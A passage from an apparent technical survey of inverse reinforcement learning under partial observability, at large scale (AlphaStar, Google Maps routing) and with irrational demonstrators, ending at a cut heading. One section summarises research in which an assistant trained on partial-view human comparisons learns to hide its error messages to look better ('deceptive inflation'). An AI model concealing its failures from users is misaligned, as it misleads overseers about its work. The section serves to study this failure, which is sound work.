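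The second candidate is closer to the true reward but leads to a worse policy, because it rewards the agent for listening. The first undervalues the prize by almost half, but this does not change the best policy.

When the learner has only recordings of the expert's actions and observations, it can reconstruct the expert's beliefs about the state by Bayes' rule and then search for a reward in rounds, as in a fully observed problem. But each round requires planning over beliefs instead of states. In experiments, this planning took 78.83% of the computing time on average, and the slowest run took more than eight hours.

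Choi and Kim tried three ways of choosing the next reward. The first compared the values of the expert's policy and the learner's policies, while the other two compared their feature counts. These are the results on Rock Sample, measured by the true reward:

| Number of features | Values | Feature counts, maximum margin | Feature counts, projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
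| 17 | 20.83 | 20.62 | 20.16 |
| 1,024 | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

With 1,024 features, many wrong rewards give the expert and the learner nearly equal values even though the two behave differently. Feature counts do not depend on the learned reward, so comparing them still shows the difference in behaviour. The methods that matched behaviour were more reliable even when the stated aim was to find a reward, which supports the apprenticeship view.

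All these methods require the learner to know how accurate the expert's observations are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents a method that needs neither this knowledge nor a solution to the planning problem. It applies only to stopping problems, in which an agent gathers evidence until it is ready to make a final choice, as in a single game of Tiger.

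### False beliefs and unusual desires

Suppose a person playing Tiger always listens once and then opens the door where they didn't hear the tiger. They may know that their hearing is 85% accurate and face a penalty of only 20 for opening the tiger's door. Or the penalty may be 100, but they wrongly believe that their hearing is 96% accurate. With a discount factor of 0.75, listening once is the best policy in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell them apart however many games they watched.

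A robot that learns from this person and also hears with 85% accuracy needs to know which explanation is correct. If the true penalty for opening the tiger's door is 100 and the robot infers 20, it will open a door after one sound and lose an average of 6.5 each time. One way to find out is to tell the person how accurate their hearing is. If their penalty is 100, they will start waiting for a lead of two, but if it is 20, they will carry on as before.

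Without such an experiment, the learner can infer beliefs and rewards together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives each candidate agent a reward and a prior belief about the world, then computes a joint posterior from the agent's actions. In one example, a person walks past several places to eat on the way to a vegetarian café, and the route is also consistent with heading for a noodle shop that is closed. If the person believed the shop was open, the route suggests that they like noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route gives no information about how much they like noodles. In the posterior, a stronger belief that the shop was open therefore goes with a stronger taste for noodles. People also gave several explanations when Evans and colleagues asked them to explain such routes.

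The same problem arises when a demonstrator is wrong about how the world works. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the expert's reward together with the transition probabilities $\hat P$ that the expert has in mind. To make the expert's actions look good, the learner can either raise the reward of the states they lead to or make $\hat P$ more optimistic about reaching good states. It cannot tell a truly high reward from false optimism by the actions alone, so Wei and colleagues added a term for the accuracy of $\hat P$:

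$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

The first part measures how well the estimated policy $\hat\pi$ predicts the expert's actions, and the second measures how well the model attributed to the expert predicts what happened. A large $\lambda$ means the learner assumes the expert's model of the world is accurate. In Tiger, a similar assumption would favour a cost of 20 over a cost of 100 combined with an expert who overestimates how accurately it hears.

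A large $\lambda$, which assumes that the expert's beliefs are accurate, also has the benefit of making the learner avoid unfamiliar states. The model has to be accurate for the recorded transitions but is not constrained elsewhere, and the fitting procedure makes it pessimistic there. In simulated robot tasks, this method outperformed the best existing methods for learning from recorded data alone. The result shows that the assumption helps produce good policies, but it does not show that real experts' beliefs are accurate.

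Rawat and Rust warn that a learner that wrongly assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are correct will infer the wrong reward. If researchers already know the reward, they can infer the demonstrator's beliefs instead. For example, tennis players want to win the point, so their choice of serve can reveal what they believe about their chances.

### When the record leaves something out

Economists account for information missing from their data by adding hidden payoffs, which are usually independent from one step to the next, but a lot of missing information persists across steps. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the patients with low blood pressure, about a quarter of them, and treatment B to the rest. If the data set omits blood pressure, a conventional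 learner infers that B is better for everyone and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. A system that plans with the inferred reward will prescribe B to every patient, including those who need A.

Nothing in the data can show whether the doctors made mistakes or the record is incomplete. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and ask how much information must then be missing. They give each patient $n$ a hidden factor $z_n$, which stands for everything the doctor knew that the record omits, and look for the smallest factors that explain the treatments:

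$$\min_{z,\theta}\ \sum_n\|z_n\|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{n,t}\big\|a_{nt}-\pi^*_{\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\|\le\zeta$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded state of patient $n$ at time $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the treatment, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy under the learned reward and $\zeta$ is the mismatch the researcher will tolerate. If the reward could multiply $z_n$ by any number, the learner could make every $z_n$ tiny without changing the reward. Benac and colleagues therefore fix the scale by adding $z_n$ directly to the rewards of particular treatments near particular recorded states.

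Their algorithm first fits one reward to all the patients with every $z_n$ set to zero, as ordinary IRL does. It then freezes this reward and finds the smallest adjustments that account for the remaining differences, so that the hidden factors explain only what the record cannot. In the example, patients who received A would need an adjustment in favour of A, while those who received B would need little or none.

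Benac and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. The adjustments grew with the amount of missing information, stayed small when that information did not matter, and separated patients by the hidden reason for their treatment. The method is therefore useful for warning that a data set may lack relevant information. But because the adjustments enter through the reward, a doctor with unusual preferences could look the same as one with extra information.

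### A teacher who can see the tiger

An expert who can see the tiger opens the prize door every time and never listens. A learner that cannot see the tiger but copies the expert's actions will also never listen. Because the expert opened each door about half the time, the learner opens a door at random and loses 45 on average.

Inferring the reward does not solve this problem either. An expert who never makes a mistake reveals only that opening the prize door is better than listening or opening the tiger's door. But the learner needs to know how bad meeting the tiger is to decide how long to listen. If there were no penalty for meeting the tiger, opening a door at random would be the best policy. With a penalty of 100, the learner should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The informed expert opens the prize door in both cases.

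*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) calls this difference in knowledge "information asymmetry". To address it, the paper gives the learner a task specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually, or until something else happens. In Tiger, the specification could require at least a 95% chance of never opening the tiger's door in each game. Opening a door after one sound would violate it, because the learner would meet the tiger 15% of the time, but waiting for a lead of two sounds would satisfy it. Listening forever would also satisfy it, so the learner still needs a reward that gives it a reason to open a door.

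Their algorithm extends maximum causal entropy IRL by requiring the policy in each round to meet the specification. Finding that policy is difficult because it may depend only on what the learner observes:

$$\nu(s,a)=\mu(s)\sum_z O(z\mid s)\,\sigma(a\mid z)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the discounted time the learner spends in state $s$, $\nu(s,a)$ is the discounted time it spends there taking action $a$, and $\sigma(a\mid z)$ is the probability of taking that action after observing $z$. The problem is nonconvex because it multiplies two unknowns, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum. Djeumou and colleagues replace the product with a linear approximation around the current policy and solve the resulting linear program for a nearby policy. They then calculate how well the new policy actually performs. If it is an improvement, they keep it and allow a larger change next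 time; otherwise, they discard it and try a smaller change.

This policy has no memory, so in the Tiger problem it could not count sounds. The method adds memory by giving the learner a small controller and treating each combination of a state and a memory node as a new state.

One test used a maze in which the agent sees only the walls around it and slips 10% of the time. The specification was to avoid the traps with a probability of at least 90%. These are the losses in performance when the researchers replaced an expert with limited sight by one who could see the whole maze:

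| Learner | Loss without the specification | Loss with the specification |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 57% | Almost none |
| Ten memory nodes | 18% | Almost none |

In a harder game called Avoid, the agent had to reach an exit without being detected by two players who followed unknown routes. The learner failed without a specification but learned an optimal policy with one.

The researchers also simulated a wheeled robot in a village. A person drove it to its destination ten times, mostly keeping to the road but often crossing gravel. The robot could see only four grid squares in each direction and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. The learner avoided gravel only when it was also given a specification to stay off gravel until it reached the goal. The researchers scored the learner with a reward that penalised gravel heavily, so the specification corrected the demonstrations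 as well as filling in what the robot could not see. The results are good evidence for combining demonstrations with other information, but they also show how much the specification contributed, and writing it required knowing in advance that traps and gravel were bad.

The method handled much larger problems than Choi and Kim's, the largest of which had 129 states. It found a policy for a pursuit game with 36,361 states within an hour, while the standard planners in the comparison found none. But on small problems, the planner SARSOP was faster and often slightly better. The algorithm also requires the transition and observation probabilities.

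### Comparing behaviour that people only partly see

Asking people to compare trajectories can resolve ambiguities that demonstrations leave, but people do not always see everything that happened. A software assistant, for example, may run hundreds of commands while its user reads only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what a learner can infer from such comparisons. They assume that a person who sees $o$ forms a belief $B(\tau\mid o)$ about which trajectory $\tau$ produced it. The person is still Boltzmann-rational, but compares expected returns under this belief:

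$$ \bar G(o)=\sum_\tau B(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau)$$

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install software and can hide its error messages. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, and a hidden failure does twice as much damage as a visible one because nobody repairs it. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant tried, failed and hid the errors, and a 90% chance that it never tried.

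| What happened | Log | True value | Value to the user who reads the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Failure, errors shown | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Failure, errors hidden | Empty | −10 | −1 |
| No attempt | Empty | 0 | −1 |

Trying openly is worth 0.5 on average. Trying and hiding any errors is worth −2, but it appears to the user to be worth 2.5. A learner that ignores the user's limited view will therefore train the assistant to hide its errors.

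Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy looks better because people overestimate it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which an assistant does worse at its task to avoid being underestimated, for instance by producing long logs that the user would rather not read. They prove that when a given trajectory always produces the same observations, a policy that looks best to people but is not optimal must show at least one of these failures relative to an optimal policy that does not look best.

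Including the user's limited view in the model can still leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose the learner knows exactly what the user sees and believes, and has unlimited comparisons. It can then work out that an empty log is worth −1 to the user, averaged over two possible outcomes, a hidden failure and no attempt. That average fits the true values, −10 for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt, but it also fits 35 and −5, because $0.1\times35-0.9\times5=-1$. Under the second pair of values, trying and hiding errors is worth 20.5, so the assistant would again learn to hide them.

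Lang and colleagues prove exactly which alternatives remain. A return function $\tilde G$ fits the comparisons if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a return function that averages to zero under the person's belief after every possible observation. In the example, $G'$ is 45 for a hidden failure, −5 for no attempt and zero otherwise. This ambiguity is more serious than potential-based shaping, because it can change which policy is best.

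The ambiguity can also disappear. $G'$ must be a sum of rewards for individual states, and in Lang and colleagues' example of the long logs, only the zero function meets both conditions. Small mistakes in the model of the user's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. In four simulated tests, a learner that ignored the user's limited view always chose the wrong action, while a learner with a correct model of that view chose the best action in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that test did not determine the answer.

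Nobody can write down what a user believes about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether the software works and how much damage has occurred. If the user cares only about these two features, the value of a hidden failure is no longer a separate unknown. The learner can infer how bad damage is from the comparison between error messages and empty logs, then apply the same value to damage the user did not see. With the numbers above, it would correctly infer −10 for a hidden failure.

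More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that people believe they have seen. The learner does not need to know people's features exactly, as long as its own model can represent them. They propose using the internal representations of large AI models for this purpose, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

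Sometimes the learner has to guess the hidden state. A chatbot can record a user's words but not their intentions, and the same words may deserve different answers after different conversations. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that estimates the hidden state with an imperfect model and then infers a reward from comparisons. Their upper bound on its error has three parts. The first comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as people provide more. The second comes from the imperfect model and remains however many comparisons there are. The third is a bias from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable.

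Mistakes in the model can accumulate, because each belief is the starting point for the next. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the average error in the belief stays bounded if

$$\alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1$$

where this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the entropy weight. The number $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent starts from different states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures the same overlap for observations. Both run from 0 to 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the errors from all past steps add up to at most twice the limit for a single step.

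The condition holds when the effect of past states fades quickly, so that old mistakes stop mattering. The Tiger problem does not meet it. The tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so $\kappa_P$ is 0. With 85% accurate hearing, $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.3, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 3.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the learner's beliefs may still be accurate enough in a problem that fails it, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

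## Very large state and action spaces

Djeumou and colleagues' largest problem had 36,361 states. The road network in Google Maps has about 200 million states, and a player of the strategy game StarCraft II chooses among about $10^{26}$ actions at each step. Size makes IRL harder in three ways. The learner has to plan again for every candidate reward, it needs information about what the demonstrator does in states that the demonstrations may never reach, and it has to compare each chosen action with alternatives the demonstrator didn't take. A method can solve one of these problems without reducing the others.

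### Planning for every candidate reward

A learner can plan by sweeping through all the states and updating the value of each with the Bellman equation. If any action can lead to any state, one sweep takes about $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With 200 million states and ten actions, that is $4\times10^{17}$ operations, or 2 billion if each action has only one possible outcome in each state.

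Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps with a discount factor of 0.9 and nearly 700 with 0.99. Policy iteration, which alternates between calculating a policy's exact value and improving the policy, takes only a few rounds, but each round takes about $|S|^3$ operations. The learner repeats this computation for every reward it tries.

If the learner divides each continuous variable into ten steps, six variables give a million states and twelve give a trillion. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

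Hotz and Miller's 1993 method, from economics, avoids planning again for each candidate reward. The learner first estimates the demonstrator's policy by counting how often people choose each action in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ features, the learner then computes the discounted total of each feature under that policy. This requires solving $K+1$ systems of linear equations, one for each feature and one for the hidden payoffs. The learner can then try new weights by taking a different weighted sum of the same totals. However, errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward, and in a very large environment most states have no observed choices to count.

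Another option is to replace the table of values with a neural network and train it to satisfy the Bellman equation approximately. If the network violates the equation by up to 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, its values can be wrong by up to $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$. An error that is the same in every state doesn't affect behaviour, which depends only on differences in value. But if the errors vary between states, the learner may adjust the reward to compensate for its planning errors. Rawat and Rust also report that an estimator published by Oğuz and Bray in 2026 avoids the inner planning loop, works with neural-network rewards and runs up to a thousand times faster.

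### One exception among a million states

Faster planning does not reduce the amount of data the learner needs. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that learning the feasible set accurately can require a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states. This holds even in a linear MDP, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

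The proof uses a very simple environment, which can be pictured as a million rooms, each with a green button and a red one. An episode starts in a random room and ends when the expert presses a button. The only feature is 1 for green and 0 for red, so green has the same reward $\theta$ in every room and red has a reward of zero. The learner only has to find $\theta$.

If the expert presses green in every room, any $\theta\ge0$ fits. But if the expert presses red in just one room, that room requires $\theta\le0$ while the others require $\theta\ge0$, so the feasible set shrinks to the trivial reward, $\theta=0$. To rule out such an exception, the learner has to check nearly every room. Even if it can choose which rooms to ask about, after half a million questions it still has a 50% chance of having missed the exception.

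The difficulty lies entirely in learning the expert's policy. If the learner already knows that policy, Lazzati and colleagues show that the amount of exploration it needs depends on the number of features and the length of the task, but not on the number of states. Even if nearby states are assumed to have similar features, the learner still needs expert data from every state. Assuming that the expert's chosen actions also have similar features in nearby states can help, but the learner then succeeds by reconstructing the expert's policy exactly.

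*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extended the result to experts whose policies are suboptimal by a known amount and to some environments without the linear structure.

### Scoring a reward instead of accepting or rejecting it

The lower bound is so severe because the feasible set treats a reward that fails in one room out of a million like one that fails in all of them. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score, the amount the expert loses under a candidate reward compared with the best possible policy:

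$$C(R)=\max_{\pi}V_R(\pi)-V_R(\pi_E)$$

Here $V_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the reward $R$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. A score of zero means the reward is in the feasible set. In the million-room example, the expert with one exception scores one millionth under $\theta=1$, so a learner with any reasonable tolerance would accept that reward.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, checks one candidate reward at a time:

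1. It explores the environment to learn the transition probabilities, without using the demonstrations.
2. It estimates the expert's feature counts from the demonstrations, as in apprenticeship learning, and uses them to calculate the expert's total under the candidate reward.
3. It plans with the candidate reward to estimate the best achievable total.
4. It subtracts the expert's total from the best total and accepts the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

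In a linear MDP with $d$ features and episodes of $H$ steps, the number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $H^3d/\epsilon^2$ and does not depend on the number of states. Without the linear structure, a learner that must be able to score any possible reward needs a number of exploration episodes that grows with the square of the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better.

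This is progress on the data problem, but the algorithm tests rewards that someone else has to propose, and Lazzati and colleagues did not evaluate it experimentally. The score also does not reduce the ambiguity about the reward, since a reward of zero everywhere has a perfect score.

The score gives little information about the alternatives, as the paper's own example shows. An expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a bowl of vegetable soup, and always eats the muffin.

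| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly preferred | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup slightly preferred, cake hated | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Soup loved, muffin and cake hated | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The score correctly rules out the last reward. But the second and third rewards get the same score, although the second is nearly right and the third would lead a robot that had run out of muffins to serve soup.

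### Faster rates with known features

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes is easier to learn from, because one odd choice no longer rules out a reward. If a maximum causal entropy demonstrator presses green 999,999 times and red once, the best estimate of $\theta$ is about 13.8 times the entropy weight.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 how quickly such a learner improves with more demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions. With $n$ demonstrations, the part of this divergence due to limited data falls in proportion to $1/n$, while earlier results guaranteed only $1/\sqrt n$ for the corresponding loss. Cutting this error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred.

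This is because, near the best weights, the loss grows with the square of the error in the weights, and that error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

If the environment is deterministic and the model of the expert is correct, the expected divergence between the learner and the expert is about $d/(2n)$ for large $n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With 100 features and 5,000 demonstrations, the expected divergence is about 0.01. With a divergence of 0.01, the probability of any event differs between the learner and the expert by at most about 7 percentage points. These figures do not depend on the number of states. The demonstrations also do not have to cover every state, whereas earlier theorems on recovering the weights required them to.

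The squared error in the weights also falls as $1/n$, but errors count only to the extent that they change behaviour in the demonstrated environment. A learner that watches careful drivers could badly misjudge the penalty for hitting a cyclist and still have a small error by this measure. The fast rate is therefore more useful for imitation than for applying the reward in a new environment. It also requires the right features, and finding them is much of the difficulty when the input is a camera image. For environments with random outcomes, it is not known whether any algorithm can be both as accurate as possible and fast enough to run.

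### Actions the demonstrator did not take

The muffin example has only two untaken actions, but in a large action space almost every action is untaken. If a state has a million possible actions and the learner sees 1,000 choices there, at least 99.9% of the actions never appear. Some of these unseen actions may be terrible, while others may be nearly as good as the ones the demonstrator chose.

The noisy models of the demonstrator need a value for every possible action, because they divide the exponential of the chosen action's value by the sum of the exponentials of all the actions' values. With $10^{26}$ actions, a computer that added a billion terms per second would need about three billion years to calculate that sum for one state. A learner can estimate the sum from a sample of actions, or avoid it, as adversarial IRL does, by comparing the demonstrator's actions with those of its own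 policy. In both cases it learns only about the alternatives it tries, and has to guess about the others based on how similar they are.

The sum also makes the inferred preference depend on how the designer divides up the actions. In the two-square corridor, the robot gives the command "right" 71% of the time, from which the learner infers that "right" has a Q-value 0.9 higher than "left". Suppose that the robot's control panel has several identical buttons for "right", that the robot still goes right 71% of the time, and that it presses each of these buttons equally often. A learner that treats every button as a separate action reaches a different conclusion:

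| Buttons for "right" | Chance of pressing each one | Inferred advantage of each over "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 24% | −0.20 |
| 10 | 7% | −1.40 |

With three buttons, the learner infers that the robot prefers to go left. In general, $m$ copies of an action lower its inferred value by $\alpha\log m$, where $\alpha$ is the entropy weight. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which painting half of a city's buses a different colour appears to create a new means of transport. In their version of the model, the error comes from giving each button its own independent hidden payoff. A learner that assumes a flawless demonstrator avoids this problem, because copying an action does not change which action is best, but it gets much less information from each choice.

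Continuous actions raise a similar issue. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define entropy relative to a reference measure, which specifies how much weight each range of actions gets before any reward is considered. For a car, the designer could spread this weight evenly over steering angles or over the turning circles they produce. These two choices yield different rewards from the same driving, and the designer cannot tell from the demonstrations which measure is right.

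### Choosing an action in parts

A StarCraft II action consists of a type, such as "move" or "build", the units that should carry it out, a target, and a time to act next. A factored model chooses these parts one after another, with each choice depending on the earlier ones:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi(a_1\mid s)\,\pi(a_2\mid s,a_1)\,\pi(a_3\mid s,a_1,a_2)\cdots$$

If an action has four parts with 1,000 options each, there are $10^{12}$ possible actions, but the model can choose one by computing only 4,000 probabilities. This solves the computing problem for imitation, because a network can calculate the probability of any human action and be trained to increase it.

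Factoring actions into parts makes the inferred reward depend on how the parts are ordered and grouped, because that structure becomes an assumption about how the player thinks. Suppose a unit can stop or move to any of 1,000 places, and a player stops half the time and spreads the moves evenly. A learner that compares all 1,001 complete actions infers that stopping is worth $6.9\alpha$ more than any particular move. If the learner instead assumes that the player first decides whether to move, and values moving by its best destination, it infers that stopping and moving are equally good. Factoring also provides no evidence about combinations that no player has tried.

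Duplicate actions are common in real games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that different actions in the game can have similar or identical effects, which made one of their standard training corrections inefficient.

### Learning rewards from the screen

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tested adversarial IRL on games with image input. Each input was four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid, one of the harder tasks in robotics research at the time. The games had few actions, so the experiment mainly tested large state spaces. The demonstrations were eight games played by an agent trained on the true score.

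Small errors also matter more in games than in most simulated robot tasks. A shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing, so the reward can change sharply between nearly identical images. If the expert dodges an obstacle sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, a learner that gives both directions similar rewards may waver between them and crash.

Adversarial IRL with image-processing networks did no better than random play on Atari games. Tucker and colleagues made three changes to the method. They trained the discriminator on a longer history of the learner's play, because it had been memorising small batches. They kept the average and spread of the learned reward constant to give the policy a steadier target. They also compressed the reward network's input images with an autoencoder, which learns to rebuild an image from a short code. Ordinary autoencoders tended to leave out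 small objects such as the ball, so the researchers designed one that assigns each pixel to a type of object.

In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions played about as well as the expert. Most of the improvement came from the longer history, and the autoencoder made no difference. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the expert scored over 400 points. The original method scored zero, and the improved versions scored some points but far fewer than the expert. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

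Even the result on Catcher does not show that the learned reward was correct, because Tucker and colleagues measured the true score of the policy trained alongside it. At the time, reinforcement learning with a known score already outperformed humans on 70% of Atari games, so the difficulty was in learning the reward.

Later work made progress by giving the learner more than demonstrations. T-REX, published by Daniel Brown and colleagues in 2019, learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and on Atari games it often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. Jelley and colleagues' Bleeding Edge agent, which also received only the screen as input, combined demonstrations with preferences. Both results suggest that demonstrations work best alongside other evidence.

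### AlphaStar and human replays

DeepMind's AlphaStar is the best-known success with a very large action space. A game of StarCraft II lasts about ten minutes, or tens of thousands of time steps, and players see only the enemy units near their own. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a factored policy to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players.

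AlphaStar was then trained further with reinforcement learning. The main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. AlphaStar also received rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game, measured by the order of its first 20 units and buildings and by what it produced over the whole game. A penalty discouraged large differences between its action probabilities and those of the imitation policy. The final agent ranked above 99.8% of human players.

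The researchers measured the effect of human data in a smaller experiment with one map and one of the game's three races. The scores are Elo ratings, on a scale where a bot that does nothing has 0 and the game's strongest built-in bot tested has 603:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point | 1,020 |
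| As above, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| As above, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the game's "very easy" bot, which had a rating of 418. Starting with imitation and then training only on the usual objective raised the rating just 84 points above imitation alone. Most of the further gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that can already fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, and it is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

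AlphaStar's designers supplied a reward for winning, so it never had to infer what players wanted. Its success is strong evidence that demonstrations can guide a search through an enormous action space, but not that a learner could recover the reward in such a space. Designers have also supplied the reward for its successors. AlphaStar Unplugged, a 2023 project that learned only from recorded games, used each game's result as the reward and won 90% of its games against the earlier imitation agent.

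### Two hundred million road segments

The clearest large-scale success of IRL itself is in route planning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward model with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application.

Each road segment is a state and each turn is an action. Every segment has a negative reward that depends on features such as travel time, distance, surface and speed limit, and the trip ends at a known destination. The learner searches for rewards that give the routes people took the highest total reward.

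The new model recommended exactly the route the traveller took on 50% of driving trips worldwide, compared with 43% for a system that picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For two-wheelers such as mopeds, measured only in test cities, the new model matched 56% of trips and the same system matched 45%. These are relative gains of 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers.

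Several features of routing keep the costs of scale down:

- The map supplies the transitions, and a turn always leads to the same segment. The learner needs no exploration and can plan with fast shortest-path algorithms.
- A driver at a junction usually has fewer than ten options, so the sum over alternatives is short and nobody has to guess which actions were available.
- The destination is known for every trip. The learner does not have to discover the traveller's goal, only what they dislike on the way to it.
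- Most trips stay within one region, so the researchers could split the world into regions and train a separate model for each in parallel.
- People supply an enormous number of demonstrations by using the product.

Even so, training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor. The researchers simplified the map by merging road segments where drivers had no choice of turn and splitting up unusually complicated junctions, which made training 2.7 times as fast. They also changed the model of the driver. Maximum entropy IRL considers every possible path to the destination, while maximum margin planning considers only the best one. Their method, receding horizon inverse planning, considers all the options for a fixed number of turns and assumes the driver takes the best route from there. With a horizon of ten turns, it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL and was slightly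 more accurate. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest.

The choice of algorithm mattered less than the form of the reward. These are the shares of exact matches for driving in nine test cities:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Maximum entropy, weighted features | 45.2% |
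| Maximum entropy, neural network | 45.4% |
| Maximum entropy, a separate parameter for every segment | 49.2% |
| Maximum entropy, neural network and segment parameters | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon, neural network and segment parameters | 50.3% |

Routing is also one of the best practical arguments for learning a reward instead of a policy. A policy would need separate directions for each of 200 million possible destinations, while one set of segment costs works for all of them. Google can compute these costs in advance, then run an ordinary route search when someone asks for directions.

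But the learned costs do not reflect only preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model corrected for this error by learning a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads and restored the sensible route. The trips also came from people using navigation, so earlier recommendations probably influenced some of the routes that the model learned to reproduce.

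Models trained in one region did worse in others. The researchers attribute this to local preferences, but differences in roads and map errors could also cause it. Most of the 360 million parameters are specific to individual road segments, so they contain no information about roads not yet on the map.

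## When the demonstrator is not the expert the model assumes

A driver who takes a longer road out of habit leaves the same record as one who prefers that road. Every method so far distinguishes the two by assuming how behaviour depends on the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the learner must also infer this dependence.

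We can describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The learner sees only $\pi$, and different pairs can produce the same policy, so $\pi$ alone doesn't determine $R$.

### Three robots that always go right

Three robots in the three-square corridor go right on every square:

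| Robot | Reward | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $(0,0,1)$ | Takes the action with the highest total reward |
| Contrary | $(0,0,-1)$ | Takes the action with the lowest total reward |
| Indifferent | $(0,0,0)$ | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the reward |

Moving the charger closer would help the rational robot, harm the contrary one, and make no difference to the indifferent one.

This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains when the model of the demonstrator is correct, because new environments do not reduce it. If a technician moves the charger to square 1, the rational robot goes left, and so do the contrary robot, which still seeks the lowest total, and an indifferent robot whose rule is "go towards the charger".

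Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is compatible with every policy, since some planner ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. They also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, without further assumptions, whatever a learner does, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose a helper starts on square 2 and knows only that the charger's reward is either 1 or −1. Walking to the charger earns 9 or −9, and staying away earns 0, so either choice risks a loss of 9. Tossing a coin to choose between them reduces the worst expected loss to 4.5, and no other plan does better.

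### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

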